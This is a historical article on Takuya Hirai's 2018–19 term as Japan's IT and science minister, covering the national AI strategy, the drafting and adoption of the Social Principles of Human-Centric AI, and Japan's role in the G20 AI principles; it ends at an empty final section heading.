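# Takuya Hirai as Japan's IT and science minister and the country's 2019 AI strategy

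## Hirai's appointment and his first AI plan, October to December 2018

Takuya Hirai is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) who was minister for information technology (IT) policy and for science and technology policy from October 2018 to September 2019. During those eleven months, the Japanese government adopted a set of principles for AI in society and a national AI strategy, and the G20 endorsed its own AI principles under Japan's presidency. Much of this work had started before Hirai took office, in expert panels and in ministries he did not run.

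According to *HIRAI Takuya*, an official profile from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Hirai joined the advertising agency Dentsu in 1980 and became chief executive of Nishinippon Broadcasting in 1987. He won a seat in the House of Representatives as an independent in June 2000 and joined the LDP that December. He specialized in IT within the party, becoming chair of its committee on IT strategy in 2009 and again in 2013, and directing its internet media division for a time. On 2 October 2018 he received the portfolios for IT, science and technology, intellectual property, space, and "Cool Japan", the promotion of Japanese culture abroad. Several of these portfolios involved AI, but none was a ministry.

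### Ministries, councils and panels

The Minister of State for Science and Technology Policy works in the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, and coordinates science policy across the government. In 2018, the education, industry and communications ministries, each with its own minister, ran most of the AI programmes. The government's AI action plan, *人工知能技術戦略実行計画* (Cabinet Office, August 2018), lists the department responsible for each measure. The education ministry was responsible for the school curriculum, the university entrance examination and the rules for degrees. The industry ministry was responsible for energy-saving AI chips and methods for assuring the quality of AI systems, and the communications ministry for the speech translation planned for the Tokyo Olympics. Hirai's own offices shared responsibility for some cross-ministry research programmes and led the work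 on a platform for exchanging data between sectors. On the other measures, Hirai could bring ministers together, present a plan and ask for their help.

He did this mainly in two councils. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga chaired the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, with Hirai as deputy chair and nearly all the other ministers as members. This council adopted both the principles and the strategy in 2019. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe chaired the smaller Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), whose regular members were six ministers, including Hirai, and seven outsiders from universities and business. Although he chaired neither council, Hirai opened the meetings of both and called on the speakers.

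The Promotion Council met for 18 minutes on 14 December 2018, and the CSTI met for 25 minutes on 20 December with three subjects on its agenda. Officials and expert panels drafted the strategy, since these meetings were too short for that work. The central figure on AI was Yuichiro Anzai, an adviser to the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Since 2016 he had chaired the government's AI technology council, made up largely of the heads of universities and national research institutes. In September 2018 a new strategy panel, also led by Anzai, became the core of the effort. A separate panel had been working on the principles since May.

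### What Hirai inherited

The government presented all its work in this field under the name Society 5.0. Japan's education and science ministry defines this as the society that follows the hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies (MEXT, 2020). It is meant to combine digital and physical systems to support economic growth and solve social problems at the same time. The ministry's examples are self-driving transport, local energy production and digital networks for medical care, in the countryside as well as in cities. The term was not well known outside government. At the Promotion Council's December meeting, Toshimitsu Motegi, the economic revitalisation minister, passed on a colleague's report that only a few per cent of the people at a large gathering had understood it. Motegi wanted ministers who used such terms to explain them properly, and Hirai replied that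 he and his staff had been thinking the same.

The first AI strategy under this banner, drawn up by Anzai's council, dated from March 2017. It included a roadmap to about 2030 for productivity, health and care, and mobility, and covered five policy areas: research, training, data and tools, support for start-ups, and public understanding of AI. The action plan of August 2018 turned these into measures with targets and dates. By 2025, for instance, Japan was to train tens of thousands of advanced IT specialists and several hundred thousand IT workers a year, and by 2032 every pupil was to leave school with basic IT literacy. Its drafters, who called the plan provisional, conceded that Japan trailed the United States and China in research papers, business use, training, data sharing and start-ups. They took some comfort in believing that competition for workplace data, which the big internet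 platforms had not yet gathered, was only beginning.

The plan had a cool reception in draft. The Cabinet Office's *第７回 人工知能技術戦略会議 議事録* (2018), the minutes of Anzai's council for 26 June, show Takao Nitta, the official who presented the draft, telling members that nobody had properly checked whether the measures would meet the targets. Nitta put the shortage at 50,000 advanced IT specialists and 300,000 general ones, while existing schemes trained hundreds or thousands of people. Kenichiro Yamanishi of the business federation Keidanren thought the plan merely collected what each ministry was already doing. Anzai was impatient with the whole discussion because he thought the ministries should already have been cooperating.

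On 28 September, four days before Hirai's appointment, Anzai took a draft strategy to the Promotion Council. According to the Cabinet Office's *第２回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事録* (2018), he told the ministers that Japan was short of people, timid in its investment and divided between ministries, and that it was falling behind Europe and Singapore as well as the two leaders. Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony's computer science laboratory and one of the drafters, said the group had been a little surprised to find that existing policy had no overall picture behind it. Suga then ordered that the draft be turned into a concrete "policy package", and Hirai inherited that task along with the panel.

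### Talks with outside experts

Hirai's most visible addition in the first weeks was a series of talks called "HIRAI Pitch". The Cabinet Office's *Pitch to the Minister 懇談会“HIRAI Pitch”について* (2018) describes the format as an hour a week in the minister's office with one guest from business, research or government. Reporters could stay for the minister's greeting, and a summary followed.

Several guests came to talk about AI. Masashi Sugiyama, who directed the AI centre at the research institute RIKEN, visited on 13 November. The Cabinet Office's *第４回 Pitch to the Minister 懇談会“HIRAI Pitch” 議事概要* (2018) records Sugiyama's advice to develop new techniques in Japan, combine AI with fields where the country was already strong, and train AI specialists in business and politics too. Kazuto Ataka, a Keio University professor and chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, was blunter on 4 December. According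 to the Cabinet Office's *第 11 回 Pitch to the Minister 懇談会“HIRAI Pitch” 議事概要* (2018), Ataka argued that Japan could not match American or Chinese volumes of data, paid too much for electricity and had too few engineers. Ataka added that Japan had also missed the opening phase of earlier industrial revolutions but had done well later by applying and combining other people's inventions. Ataka wanted some social security money moved to research, universities and the young.

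On 19 December, the day before the CSTI met, the guest at Hirai's "Pitch to the Minister" meeting was Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo researcher who headed the Japan Deep Learning Association. The association ran two examinations, one for generalists who plan uses of deep learning and one for engineers who build the systems. According to the Cabinet Office's *第21回 Pitch to the Minister 懇談会 “HIRAI Pitch” 議事概要* (2018), Matsuo said that the term "AI" was being applied to almost anything and that bad products might drive out good ones unless someone certified real skill. Certification was a main part of the plan Hirai presented the next morning, but he had already announced it on 14 December, so it did not come from this conversation.

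These talks are good evidence of whom Hirai listened to. His own views are hard to identify from the summaries because the officials who wrote them recorded opinions from the discussion without naming the speakers.

### The outline of 20 December

The Cabinet Office's *第３回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2018) records Hirai telling the Promotion Council on 14 December that the coming package would cover education, research, data, ethics and practical deployment. He said that everyone, from primary school pupils to working adults and in both the arts and sciences, should be able to use AI as they use reading, writing and the abacus. He asked ministries to reform their rules for a society that takes the use of AI for granted. Suga told him to bring an outline to the next CSTI meeting and finish the strategy by the following summer.

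The outline that reached the CSTI six days later was narrower. *ＡＩについて* ("On AI"; Hirai, 2018) set out policies for people, data and ethics, and put off research and deployment until summer 2019. Nobody at the meeting explained the change. The document is a short set of slides in Hirai's name, written in the style of a ministry briefing, so it is safer to treat it as the government's text than as the minister's.

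The slides listed four problems with AI skills in Japan and proposed remedies. Employers had not made clear what skills they wanted or how they would reward them, so the government would certify courses and qualifications by level and press industry to hire and pay accordingly. Far too few people understood AI well enough to use it in their own field, so universities would let students combine AI with another major. Schools and universities would teach the basics to everyone, because the general public lacked basic AI literacy. Japan also had no system for building practical skill, and a new training platform would have students work on real problems from companies and regions. The slides also gave rough numbers, which the strategy of June 2019 later revised.

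| Level of training | People a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, by the end of high school | 1,000,000 | all leavers |
| Literacy, by the end of university | 500,000 | all graduates |
| Expert | well over 100,000 | 25–30% of university and technical college students, and some high-school pupils |
| Global expert | several thousand | about 5% of experts |
| Global top | about 100 | none given |

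Little of this was new. At the September council meeting, Yoshimasa Hayashi, then education minister, had already described literacy for all by the end of high school, interdisciplinary degrees and certificates that employers could consider. The December outline added a number for every level and a firmer link to hiring and pay.

The slides gave two examples of how unreliable data could make an AI system malfunction or judge wrongly. In one, a system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign after strips of tape with lettering were put on it. In the other, a recruitment system trained on a company's past hires, most of them men, reproduced that bias in its decisions. The proposed remedies were for Japan to devise measures of data quality, lead the work to make them international standards, and set up independent bodies to evaluate AI products.

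The remedies fit the hiring case better than the road-sign case. A measure of data quality can expose a lopsided hiring record, but it does much less against someone who puts tape on a sign, because the training data is unaffected. Independent testing of the finished product is more useful against that kind of attack. The road-sign case was also known before Hirai became minister. Hideyuki Tokuda, head of the national communications research institute, had described such an attack to Anzai's council in June.

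On ethics, the slides warned that inappropriate use of big data and AI, whether malicious or unwitting, could throw society into disorder. Their examples were software that predicts reoffending with racially skewed results, and systems that judge shoppers' tastes and ability to pay without their knowledge. The plan also had a commercial motive, since ethical disputes might come to affect trade in AI products. The slides proposed settling seven principles quickly, including human-centred AI, privacy, security and fair competition, and leading the international debate. The outline does not mention job losses, which Nitta had described in June as one of the usual public worries about AI.

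Hirai's spoken version took perhaps a minute or two. In the Cabinet Office's *第４１回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議 議事録（案）* (2018), which records the speeches almost word for word, he promised to overhaul the education system, from literacy up to world-class specialists, and to build the certification scheme. He said AI could misjudge or malfunction because of its data, so people would need assurance about both the AI and the data to use it with confidence. The seven principles would be ready by the end of March. He followed the slides closely and was probably reading from a prepared text, but faulty data was the only danger he mentioned aloud. The written version also included malicious use, skewed predictions of crime and the secret profiling of shoppers. He did not speculate in either December meeting about how capable AI might become. He described it as a tool that the whole population had to learn to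 use and that the state had to make dependable.

The other speakers broadly approved. Yumiko Kajiwara, a Fujitsu executive on the CSTI, found the training plan reassuring but thought the strategy's success would depend on data, and asked for the missing parts on research and deployment. She also wanted schools to teach ethics and the liberal arts so that AI would not cause anxiety and inequality. The ministers mostly spoke for their own programmes. Masahiko Shibayama, the education minister, proposed a standard data-science curriculum for students in every faculty. Hiroshige Seko, the industry minister, saw Japan's best chance in data from factories and other workplaces. The council formally decided on a separate research programme that morning, but not on the AI outline, which Hirai had only reported. Abe closed by calling the training of people the most important point, and told Suga and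 Hirai to lead the ministries in producing Japan's first "national AI strategy" by the summer.

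## The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, adopted in March 2019

The seven principles that Hirai promised in December were nearly finished by then. A separate review council, created by Anzai's AI technology council, had written them. Its 25 members came from universities, research institutes, companies such as Toyota and Hitachi, the medical association and a volunteer group on technology for older people. Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, with Hiroaki Kitano of Sony as his deputy. The council met eight times between 8 May and 13 December 2018. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the fifth meeting was on 5 September, almost a month before Hirai became minister, and the sixth was on the afternoon of his appointment.

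### The drafting council

The minutes of the first meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), show officials asking for a text that Japan could take to the G7 and the OECD. Much of the discussion was about Japanese companies losing in the market. Matsuo said the principles would have no influence unless these companies won, and that they might already have lost. Kitano compared Japan to a football team five goals down in an away match. He argued that if Japanese firms ended up on American or Chinese platforms, they would have to do things the platforms' way, regardless of Japan's principles.

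Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, thought this was the wrong subject for a document meant for the whole world. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, wanted the document to serve both aims. He said other governments would ignore a proposal openly meant to help Japanese industry, so the council needed fine words that also worked to Japan's advantage.

Ataka objected to the phrase "human-centric" in the council's name. He said the phrase made no sense, since "artificial" already means made by humans, and should be removed. Sudoh replied that it was normal in Europe and America and sounded odd mainly in Japanese. The phrase was still being questioned in December, when Haruo Takeda of Hitachi told a UNESCO forum in Morocco that some people blamed putting humans at the centre for the damage to everything around them. He preferred "human-oriented".

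Sudoh opened the eighth meeting by correcting a report in the business daily Nikkei. On 27 November, the paper had reported on its front page that the principles would make companies accountable for their AI, and had mentioned legislation. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Sudoh said that neither the government nor the council's leaders had any such plan, and that the principles would be non-binding, a form of best practice. He also said he had heard that Hirai was quite pleased with the coverage, but did not explain why. Hirai did not attend the meeting, and this is the only mention of him in the discussion.

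Maruyama (2023), in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, used quantitative text analysis of the minutes of all eight meetings to trace how the principles developed through the topics of each session. The meetings ended before the public comments, so the analysis does not cover the further changes those comments led to in 2019.

### Definition, values and the AI-Ready Society

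The final text, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, does not strictly define AI. The drafters reviewed two existing definitions, found both vague, and chose to treat AI as "highly complex information systems in general" because it usually forms part of a larger system. Kitano had warned in December that a narrower definition would lead to fruitless arguments over which systems counted as AI. An earlier draft had focused on systems that learn from data about their surroundings, until a member pointed out that this left out programs such as AlphaGo, which can improve by playing against themselves.

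The definition of AI is so broad that almost any advanced software falls under the principles, as Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN conceded when commenters complained. This matters little because the document carries no penalties, but a law with the same definition would be very hard to apply.

The document sets out three values before its principles. "Dignity" means that people should use AI to extend their abilities, without depending on it too much or using it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. "Diversity and inclusion" means a society in which people of different backgrounds can pursue their own idea of well-being. "Sustainability" covers the environment and social inequality.

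The council called a society that could live up to these values an "AI-Ready Society", one whose people, firms and institutions have adapted to use AI effectively and safely. Creating it requires changes in five areas: people's abilities, social systems such as health care and transport, the structure of industry, the conditions for innovation, and governance. In the section on people, which is the most specific, the council says everyone should know that data can be biased and be able to distinguish statistical bias, bias from social conditions and bias introduced on purpose. In all five areas, people have to keep deciding what they are using AI for, because machines cannot set that goal for them.

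### The seven principles

The human-centric principle first says that AI must not infringe the fundamental human rights guaranteed by "the Constitution and international standards". The December draft had referred only to the Constitution of Japan. Ohya suggested adding international norms, while Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, preferred to drop the reference to constitutions because a totalitarian one might deny religious freedom. The final text followed Ohya's suggestion. The principle also requires people to decide for themselves how to use AI, and holds those who develop, supply and use it responsible for the consequences, depending on the nature of the problem. It adds that nobody should use AI to manipulate other people's decisions, and that people without information or technical skill should not be left behind.

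The principle of education and literacy applies from early childhood to old age. Under this principle, everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, whether they specialise in the arts or the sciences. Policymakers and managers need an accurate understanding of AI, including how it could be misused, and developers should study business models, social science and ethics. Schools should not be solely responsible for providing this education.

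The council's main privacy concern was that AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from records of behaviour. Under the principles, AI that uses personal data, including AI used by the government, must not violate anyone's freedom, dignity or equality. It should have mechanisms for accuracy, and people should have a real part in managing the privacy of their data. The draft had demanded that people be able to take part in the systems themselves. The council narrowed this requirement after Fukuoka objected that it could cover ordinary targeted advertising and went further than European law.

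The security principle warns that current AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. It therefore says society should fund research into the risks and ways of reducing them, manage those risks, and avoid depending on one or a few types of AI. A member of the public had worried that identical systems reacting at the same moment could throw society into disorder. Variety is a sensible protection against that, but the document does not explain who should ensure it when a few companies supply most of the market.

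The principle of fair competition only partly addresses that concentration. It does not rule out AI resources gathering in one country or company, but it forbids using such dominance to collect data unfairly, infringe sovereignty or compete unfairly. Under the principle, wealth and social influence should also not be unfairly concentrated among a few.

Fairness, accountability and transparency form a single principle, and its wording drew the most objections in December. The draft required data to be as complete and fair as possible. Shinichi Urakawa, an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan, said hardly any ordinary company could build an AI system under this requirement, because real data always has gaps. Yutaka Kidawara of the national communications research institute feared that anyone offering speech recognition would have to cover every dialect. The final text requires fair treatment,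 without unjustified discrimination, in the "design concept" of AI.

Ohya also shifted the duty to explain from a system's inner workings, which few users could follow, to when AI is in use, how its operators obtain and use data, and what they have done to make sure the results are appropriate. This is a more practical demand, but someone refused a loan could receive all of that information and still not know why they were refused.

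The seventh principle, innovation, calls for cooperation across borders and disciplines, methods for testing the quality and reliability of AI, shared computing resources, and data that can move between countries with privacy and security protected. It also calls for the government to reform rules that hinder innovation.

All seven principles address society as a whole, and legislators and government departments above all. Developers and companies are told much more briefly that they should write their own principles on the same basis and comply with them. The December draft gave them about six examples, which the final version omits. The council wanted countries to agree quickly on such rules for developers and share them in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

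### Public comments and missing risks

The Cabinet Office invited public comments from 15 January to 14 February 2019 and received 115, of which 92 came from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. By then officials had moved the council under the Promotion Council, so that its text could become the view of the whole government. On 28 February, Kitano chaired the council's last meeting before the text was adopted.

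One of the ten organisations was BSA, a software industry group. In the Cabinet Office's minutes of the February meeting, officials summarise its requests and the council's response:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Governments should consider appointing officers for the ethical and humane use of AI (with Salesforce) | Officials noted it for future policy; not in the text |
| Recognise that not all AI makes the use of personal data riskier (with an anonymous company) | Added to the privacy principle |
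| Provide safeguards where AI raises the risk of harm to individuals | Added to the privacy principle |
| Make the demand for explanations less prescriptive (with Fujitsu) | Explanations now depend on the application as well as the situation; officials kept the demand itself |

BSA got much of what it wanted, though other companies had made some of the same points. The changes mostly let companies match their precautions to the risk, which is reasonable for a text that covers both book recommendations and credit decisions.

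JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, proposed to the council that AI systems should leave room for a person to intervene. Officials drafted a clause to that effect, and Takao Nitta of the Cabinet Office compared it to the stop button for malfunctioning AI in the EU's draft guidelines. Hori replied that, in research on avoiding aircraft collisions, AI often did better than people. Kitano feared that human intervention could make a high-quality system worse and lead to deaths. Nakagawa thought Europeans saw AI as a tool to be controlled, whereas Japan hoped to work alongside it. The council removed the clause.

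Their argument holds for a system that is working well, but nobody answered Nitta's question about one that has gone wrong. The final text makes people responsible for what AI does without requiring that they be able to stop it. The communications ministry's 2017 draft guidelines for developers had included controllability among their nine principles.

The Social Principles cover bias, manipulation, profiling, cyberattack, over-dependence and the concentration of power. They do not mention weapons, although Ataka had proposed at the first meeting that Japan call for a ban in principle on military uses of AI. They also do not discuss AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. At the same meeting, the representative of Preferred Networks, a deep-learning company, had said that debates about general-purpose AI were imprecise, while Ryota Kanai, who runs an AI start-up, wanted academics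 to study such scenarios properly. In December, Kitano asked for a clear statement on people whose work disappears. The final text includes retraining for working adults and concern about inequality, but does not directly mention unemployment.

### The meeting of 29 March 2019

The Promotion Council met from 8:10 to 8:37 a.m., and the ministers had four items to cover: AI, smart cities, start-ups and a new programme of ambitious "moonshot" research. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Hirai introduced the principles together with the experts' proposal for an AI strategy, and spent most of his time on the strategy.

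Hirai argued briefly for the principles, saying that AI could not advance without public understanding and that other countries were already debating its ethics. He wanted to adopt the text that day, present it at the G20 and elsewhere, and lead the international discussion. Of the seven principles, he named human-centric AI, privacy and security. Anzai credited Sudoh's group with about a year of intensive work. Hirai asked whether the ministers agreed to adopt the draft as it stood, and nobody objected.

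The ministers who spoke next mostly discussed their own programmes, but Masatoshi Ishida, the communications minister, mentioned warnings that AI could reduce jobs and widen inequality. He treated these as anxieties to dispel, and proposed to tell the G20 about a future in which AI created new jobs and industries.

Near the end of the meeting, Motegi returned to the title. He said he understood the intention but would have preferred, as a counterpart to "AI society", a Japanese phrase meaning roughly that people are the ones who act (人が主体の). He added that the title was fine if the council had already decided on it, which it had done some minutes earlier. Hirai answered that they had been thinking of the English "human-centric" and that the question was how to express it in Japanese.

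The title stayed the same. Hirai's answer was close to the one Sudoh had given Ataka in May. It dealt with translation, but Motegi's suggestion had also touched on who should be in charge. No minister discussed the wording of any of the seven principles. The meeting covered four subjects in 27 minutes, so the ministers had little time to examine the council's work before approving it.

### Principles without penalties

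The obvious criticism of the principles is that nobody has to follow them, and members of the council recognized this. The medical association's representative asked in December whether a breach could lead to punishment. Sudoh replied that the text was a statement of ideals without binding force, and that he hoped others would write guidelines to reflect it. Takeda had said in May that real principles must allow others to point out violations and bring offenders back into line, which would require the agreement of the United States and China. Kitano doubted that the largest companies were paying attention. He said that, in his experience, Google and Amazon never mentioned the OECD's work because they intended to make their own rules.

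Shared principles may also hide disagreement. Hatakeyama and Oiso note in *Idiosyncrasies of the Japanese AI Principles* that scholars disagree about whether the many non-binding texts show real consensus or only appear to. They compared principles from Japan's communications ministry with international ones and found differences under headings that looked the same, for instance on emergencies and sustainability. Their study is mainly about that ministry's principles, but the problem applies equally to words like "fairness" in the Social Principles.

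Sudoh and the officials preferred soft law because they expected technology and society to change and wanted a text they could revise easily. They also hoped for quick international agreement, which is easier to reach when no government takes on a legal duty. Another reason was that companies were nervous. Fukuoka said the Nikkei article had shown him how readily readers mistook ideals for obligations, and Kitano thought a debate that began with the dangers of AI would end with people deciding not to use it.

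Ohya had argued in May that too much fear of regulation was also risky. In a democracy, an accident in an unregulated field can lead to very strict rules overnight, as he thought had happened with drones, and industry then has to work hard to loosen them. A light law passed in advance could prevent this. It is a good argument, particularly since Ohya shared the aim of spreading AI through society. The final text allows for legislation as one form of governance but proposes none.

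### From principles to business guidelines

The ministries gradually wrote the guidance that the council had left to others. The communications ministry published guidelines on using AI in August 2019. The industry ministry followed in July 2021 with governance guidelines meant to help companies put AI principles into practice, according to Hitachi Hyoron's *社会イノベーション事業におけるAIのガバナンスと倫理*. Sudoh's council continued to meet, and on 21 December 2022, with Sudoh and Kitano still in their posts, it heard presentations from officials of both ministries, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和4年度 第2回 人間中心のAI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022).

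In April 2024 the two ministries jointly issued the AI Guidelines for Business. Yusuke Iino (2024), in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a presentation from the industry ministry, traces their history through the Social Principles and the later guidelines. Iino cites the principles for the view that AI's large effect on society calls for appropriate development and use. He also cites the government's AI strategy council, which said in 2023 that promoting AI also requires "guardrails" against its risks. This official guidance for companies, still in the form of guidelines, came five years after the Social Principles had told them to write their own rules.

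The principles gained some political weight in 2025, when Japan passed its AI law. In a supplementary resolution on the bill, the upper house asked the government to base AI research and use on the Social Principles, with respect for human dignity as the first condition. It also asked for research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The 2019 text does not name this subject. Supplementary resolutions express what parliament expects of the government but are not part of the law.

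The OECD's policy database entry, *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), still listed the document as active and non-binding in December 2025. JEITA's *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組* (2026), published in February 2026, presents its member companies' work on AI ethics and notes that firms in the field are drawing up their own principles and guidelines. Because JEITA is describing its own members, its account is better evidence that companies have adopted principles than that they follow them.

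## Talks with Germany, the EU and the G20, April to June 2019

On 29 March, Hirai asked ministers to adopt the Social Principles and said Japan would present them at the G20 and lead the international discussion. The idea was several months old. *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*, Science & Technology Office Tokyo's summary of a Nikkei report, describes a plan to ask G20 members to adopt Japan's seven rules at the Osaka summit in June. The G20 instead took its text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, and three other Japanese ministers presided over the agreement. Hirai spent the spring discussing AI ethics with individual governments and working on a separate G20 project for smart cities.

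Japan had also tried to shape international AI principles before Hirai became minister. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, describes how Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, proposed in Takamatsu in April 2016 that the G7 lead talks on non-binding guidelines for AI developers. Her ministry had handed out a tentative list of eight principles. The other countries agreed to her proposal. In September 2017, G7 ministers meeting in Turin declared a shared vision of "human-centric A.I.", and a month later Japan's communications ministry and the OECD held a conference in Paris on AI policy.

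The communications ministry therefore had a head start of two and a half years on Hirai, and it already had working relations with the OECD. Masatoshi Ishida, its minister in 2019, told the council on 29 March that the ministry's principles for AI development had contributed to the Social Principles, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

### Tokyo, Washington and Brussels

Germany's research minister, Anja Karliczek, made her first visit to Japan in April. Her delegation had 18 people, according to JST (2019), a Japanese research funding agency. On 15 April, she and Hirai signed the *Record of Discussion* (2019) between Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research and Japan's Cabinet Office. They agreed to keep building a common international understanding of AI ethics by promoting their shared values at meetings such as the G20, but did not list those values.

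Most of the record concerns research. The Cabinet Office planned to test automated driving on the Tokyo waterfront from that autumn, and German organisations would take part. The two sides would also start discussing research on cyber security and simulation for such vehicles, and exchange information on their AI strategies and smart cities. Besides the record with Hirai, Germany's research ministry (BMBF) under Karliczek made two more declarations on AI during the visit. It agreed one with Japan's industry ministry (METI) on advanced AI, and another with MEXT that covered training and the AI centre at RIKEN.

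In Washington on 2 May, Hirai and the education minister, Masahiko Shibayama, led the Japanese side of a joint committee on science and technology. The subjects discussed included principles and ethics for using AI and joint efforts to encourage science and technology initiatives at the G20, according to the joint statement in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Cooperation with America and Europe regarding "the Moonshot Research and Development Program"* (2019). The statement gives no agreed position on AI ethics.

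Hirai went to Brussels the next day to meet two members of the European Commission, according to the Mission of Japan to the EU's *Mr Takuya Hirai, Minister of State for Science and Technology, visits Brussels* (2019). He and Andrus Ansip, the vice-president responsible for digital policy, issued a statement that was Hirai's fullest on AI to a foreign audience in these months. They said it was important to advance AI, but also to base its development and use on human-centric and ethical approaches. These approaches, they said, would build trust, help people understand and accept AI, and "develop societies that embrace it".

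This was close to Hirai's argument in March that AI could not advance without public understanding. Ethics appears in both mainly as a condition for getting people to use the technology. But officials usually draft joint statements like the Brussels text, so it is weak evidence of how Hirai himself would have put the point.

### Japan's seven principles and the EU's seven requirements

Ansip and Hirai welcomed two recent documents, the Social Principles and the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published on 8 April. They listed the seven points in each document and said that these "go hand in hand". Both lists have seven points by coincidence, and the points only partly match.

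| Japan's principle | Nearest EU requirement |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | Human agency and oversight (agency only) |
| Education | None |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety (in part) |
| Fair competition | None |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; accountability |
| Innovation | None |
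| None, though sustainability is one of Japan's three values | Environmental and societal well-being |

The Japanese and EU principles agree well on privacy and on the ideas that Japan put into one principle and the EU into three. They agree least on human oversight. The Japanese text says that people decide how to use AI and answer for the results, but earlier in the year Sudoh's council had removed a clause about leaving room for a person to intervene. Hirai was now putting his name to a statement that closely linked Japan's principles with the EU's list, which began with human agency and oversight.

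Similarly, the EU treats robustness as a quality that an AI system should have, while Japan's security principle is addressed to society as a whole and does not require AI systems to be robust.

Education, fair competition and innovation have no EU counterpart because the two lists had different purposes. The Commission was describing AI that people could trust, which a software company can work towards by making its product more transparent. Sudoh's council was writing mainly for legislators and government departments, which can make changes that a company cannot, such as reforming schools.

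The ministers' claim is fair if it means only that a government could follow both lists without contradicting itself. The Cabinet Office's Japanese version makes a stronger claim, using a phrase (軌を一にする) that means roughly "follow the same track". It also shortens the EU's "human agency and oversight" to "oversight by people", which omits agency, the part that Japan's principles share.

### The ministers' meeting in Tsukuba

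The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI on 22 May, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). All 36 members and six other countries accepted it. When G20 ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 June, The Japan Times (2019) reported that attention was on whether they could agree on the same principles. Agreement was uncertain because China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD.

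According to the *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, three ministries ran the meeting and their ministers shared the chair: Ishida for communications, Hiroshige Seko for industry and Taro Kono for foreign affairs. The following month, Yoichi Iida, a communications ministry official who co-chaired the G20's digital task force, summarized the AI session in slides. Many countries talked about AI's promise and described how they were using it, and some wanted more AI education. Developing countries said they were worried about jobs and inequality.

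The ministers agreed on a statement and attached the G20 AI Principles as an annex. The annex has two sections, and the G20 (2019) gave them different weight: it "supports" the five principles in the first section and only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments in the second. The full text, which Ibaraki Prefecture's *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合* (2020) reprints in Japanese, contains these principles:

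- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone with a stake in AI should pursue results that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality and a protected environment.
- Human-centred values and fairness. Those who develop or operate AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards, such as room for a person to make the final decision.
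- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, including at work. Anyone whom a result harms should be able to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and the logic behind it.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. Their operators should be able to trace how a result came about and should manage risks at every stage.
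- Accountability. Those who develop or operate AI should answer for its proper functioning and for compliance with the other principles, according to their role.

This text is closer to the EU's on the points where Japan and the EU differed. It provides for human decisions and treats robustness as a property of the system. Unlike the Social Principles, it also calls for the reasons behind a particular result.

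The G20 gave less weight to Japan's three additional subjects. Skills and innovation appear mainly in the recommendations, which the G20 only noted. Competition appears there briefly, as something governments should encourage when they review their rules. But the recommendations cover employment more explicitly than Japan's own document does, because they include a call for governments to support people who lose their jobs as AI spreads.

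Japan's influence is clearer in the main statement. The ministers said they shared the notion of a "human-centered future society", which Japan was promoting as Society 5.0, and committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, published a statement thanking Japan for making human-centric AI a priority of its presidency. Japan had chosen the theme and secured agreement on it, but the principles came from the OECD.

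### The leaders' declaration in Osaka

The heads of government met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In their declaration, the leaders of the G20 (2019) committed themselves to putting people at the centre of their approach to AI. They welcomed the ministers' principles but did not promise to carry them out. They also noted that the principles came from the OECD Recommendation and were non-binding, and a country faces no penalty for ignoring them.

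The G20 Research Group, which lists the commitments made at each summit, reads the sentence similarly, counting the human-centred approach as a commitment and putting the welcome for the principles in brackets. ITUC and TUAC, two international trade union bodies, observed that the declaration did not go into the specifics, but still thought the outcome important enough to follow up. London Loves Business reported that Ángel Gurría, the head of the OECD, welcomed the leaders' endorsement and told them they were affirming that AI should be centred on people and respect democratic values.

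The loose wording probably made agreement possible, since China and Saudi Arabia could welcome a text that mentions democratic values but did not bind them to anything. G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles in South Africa in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). The emphasis has since moved towards removing obstacles for companies. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reports that innovation ministers, meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, asked countries not to introduce rules that would hinder innovation, including in AI.

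### Hirai's part in the G20 text

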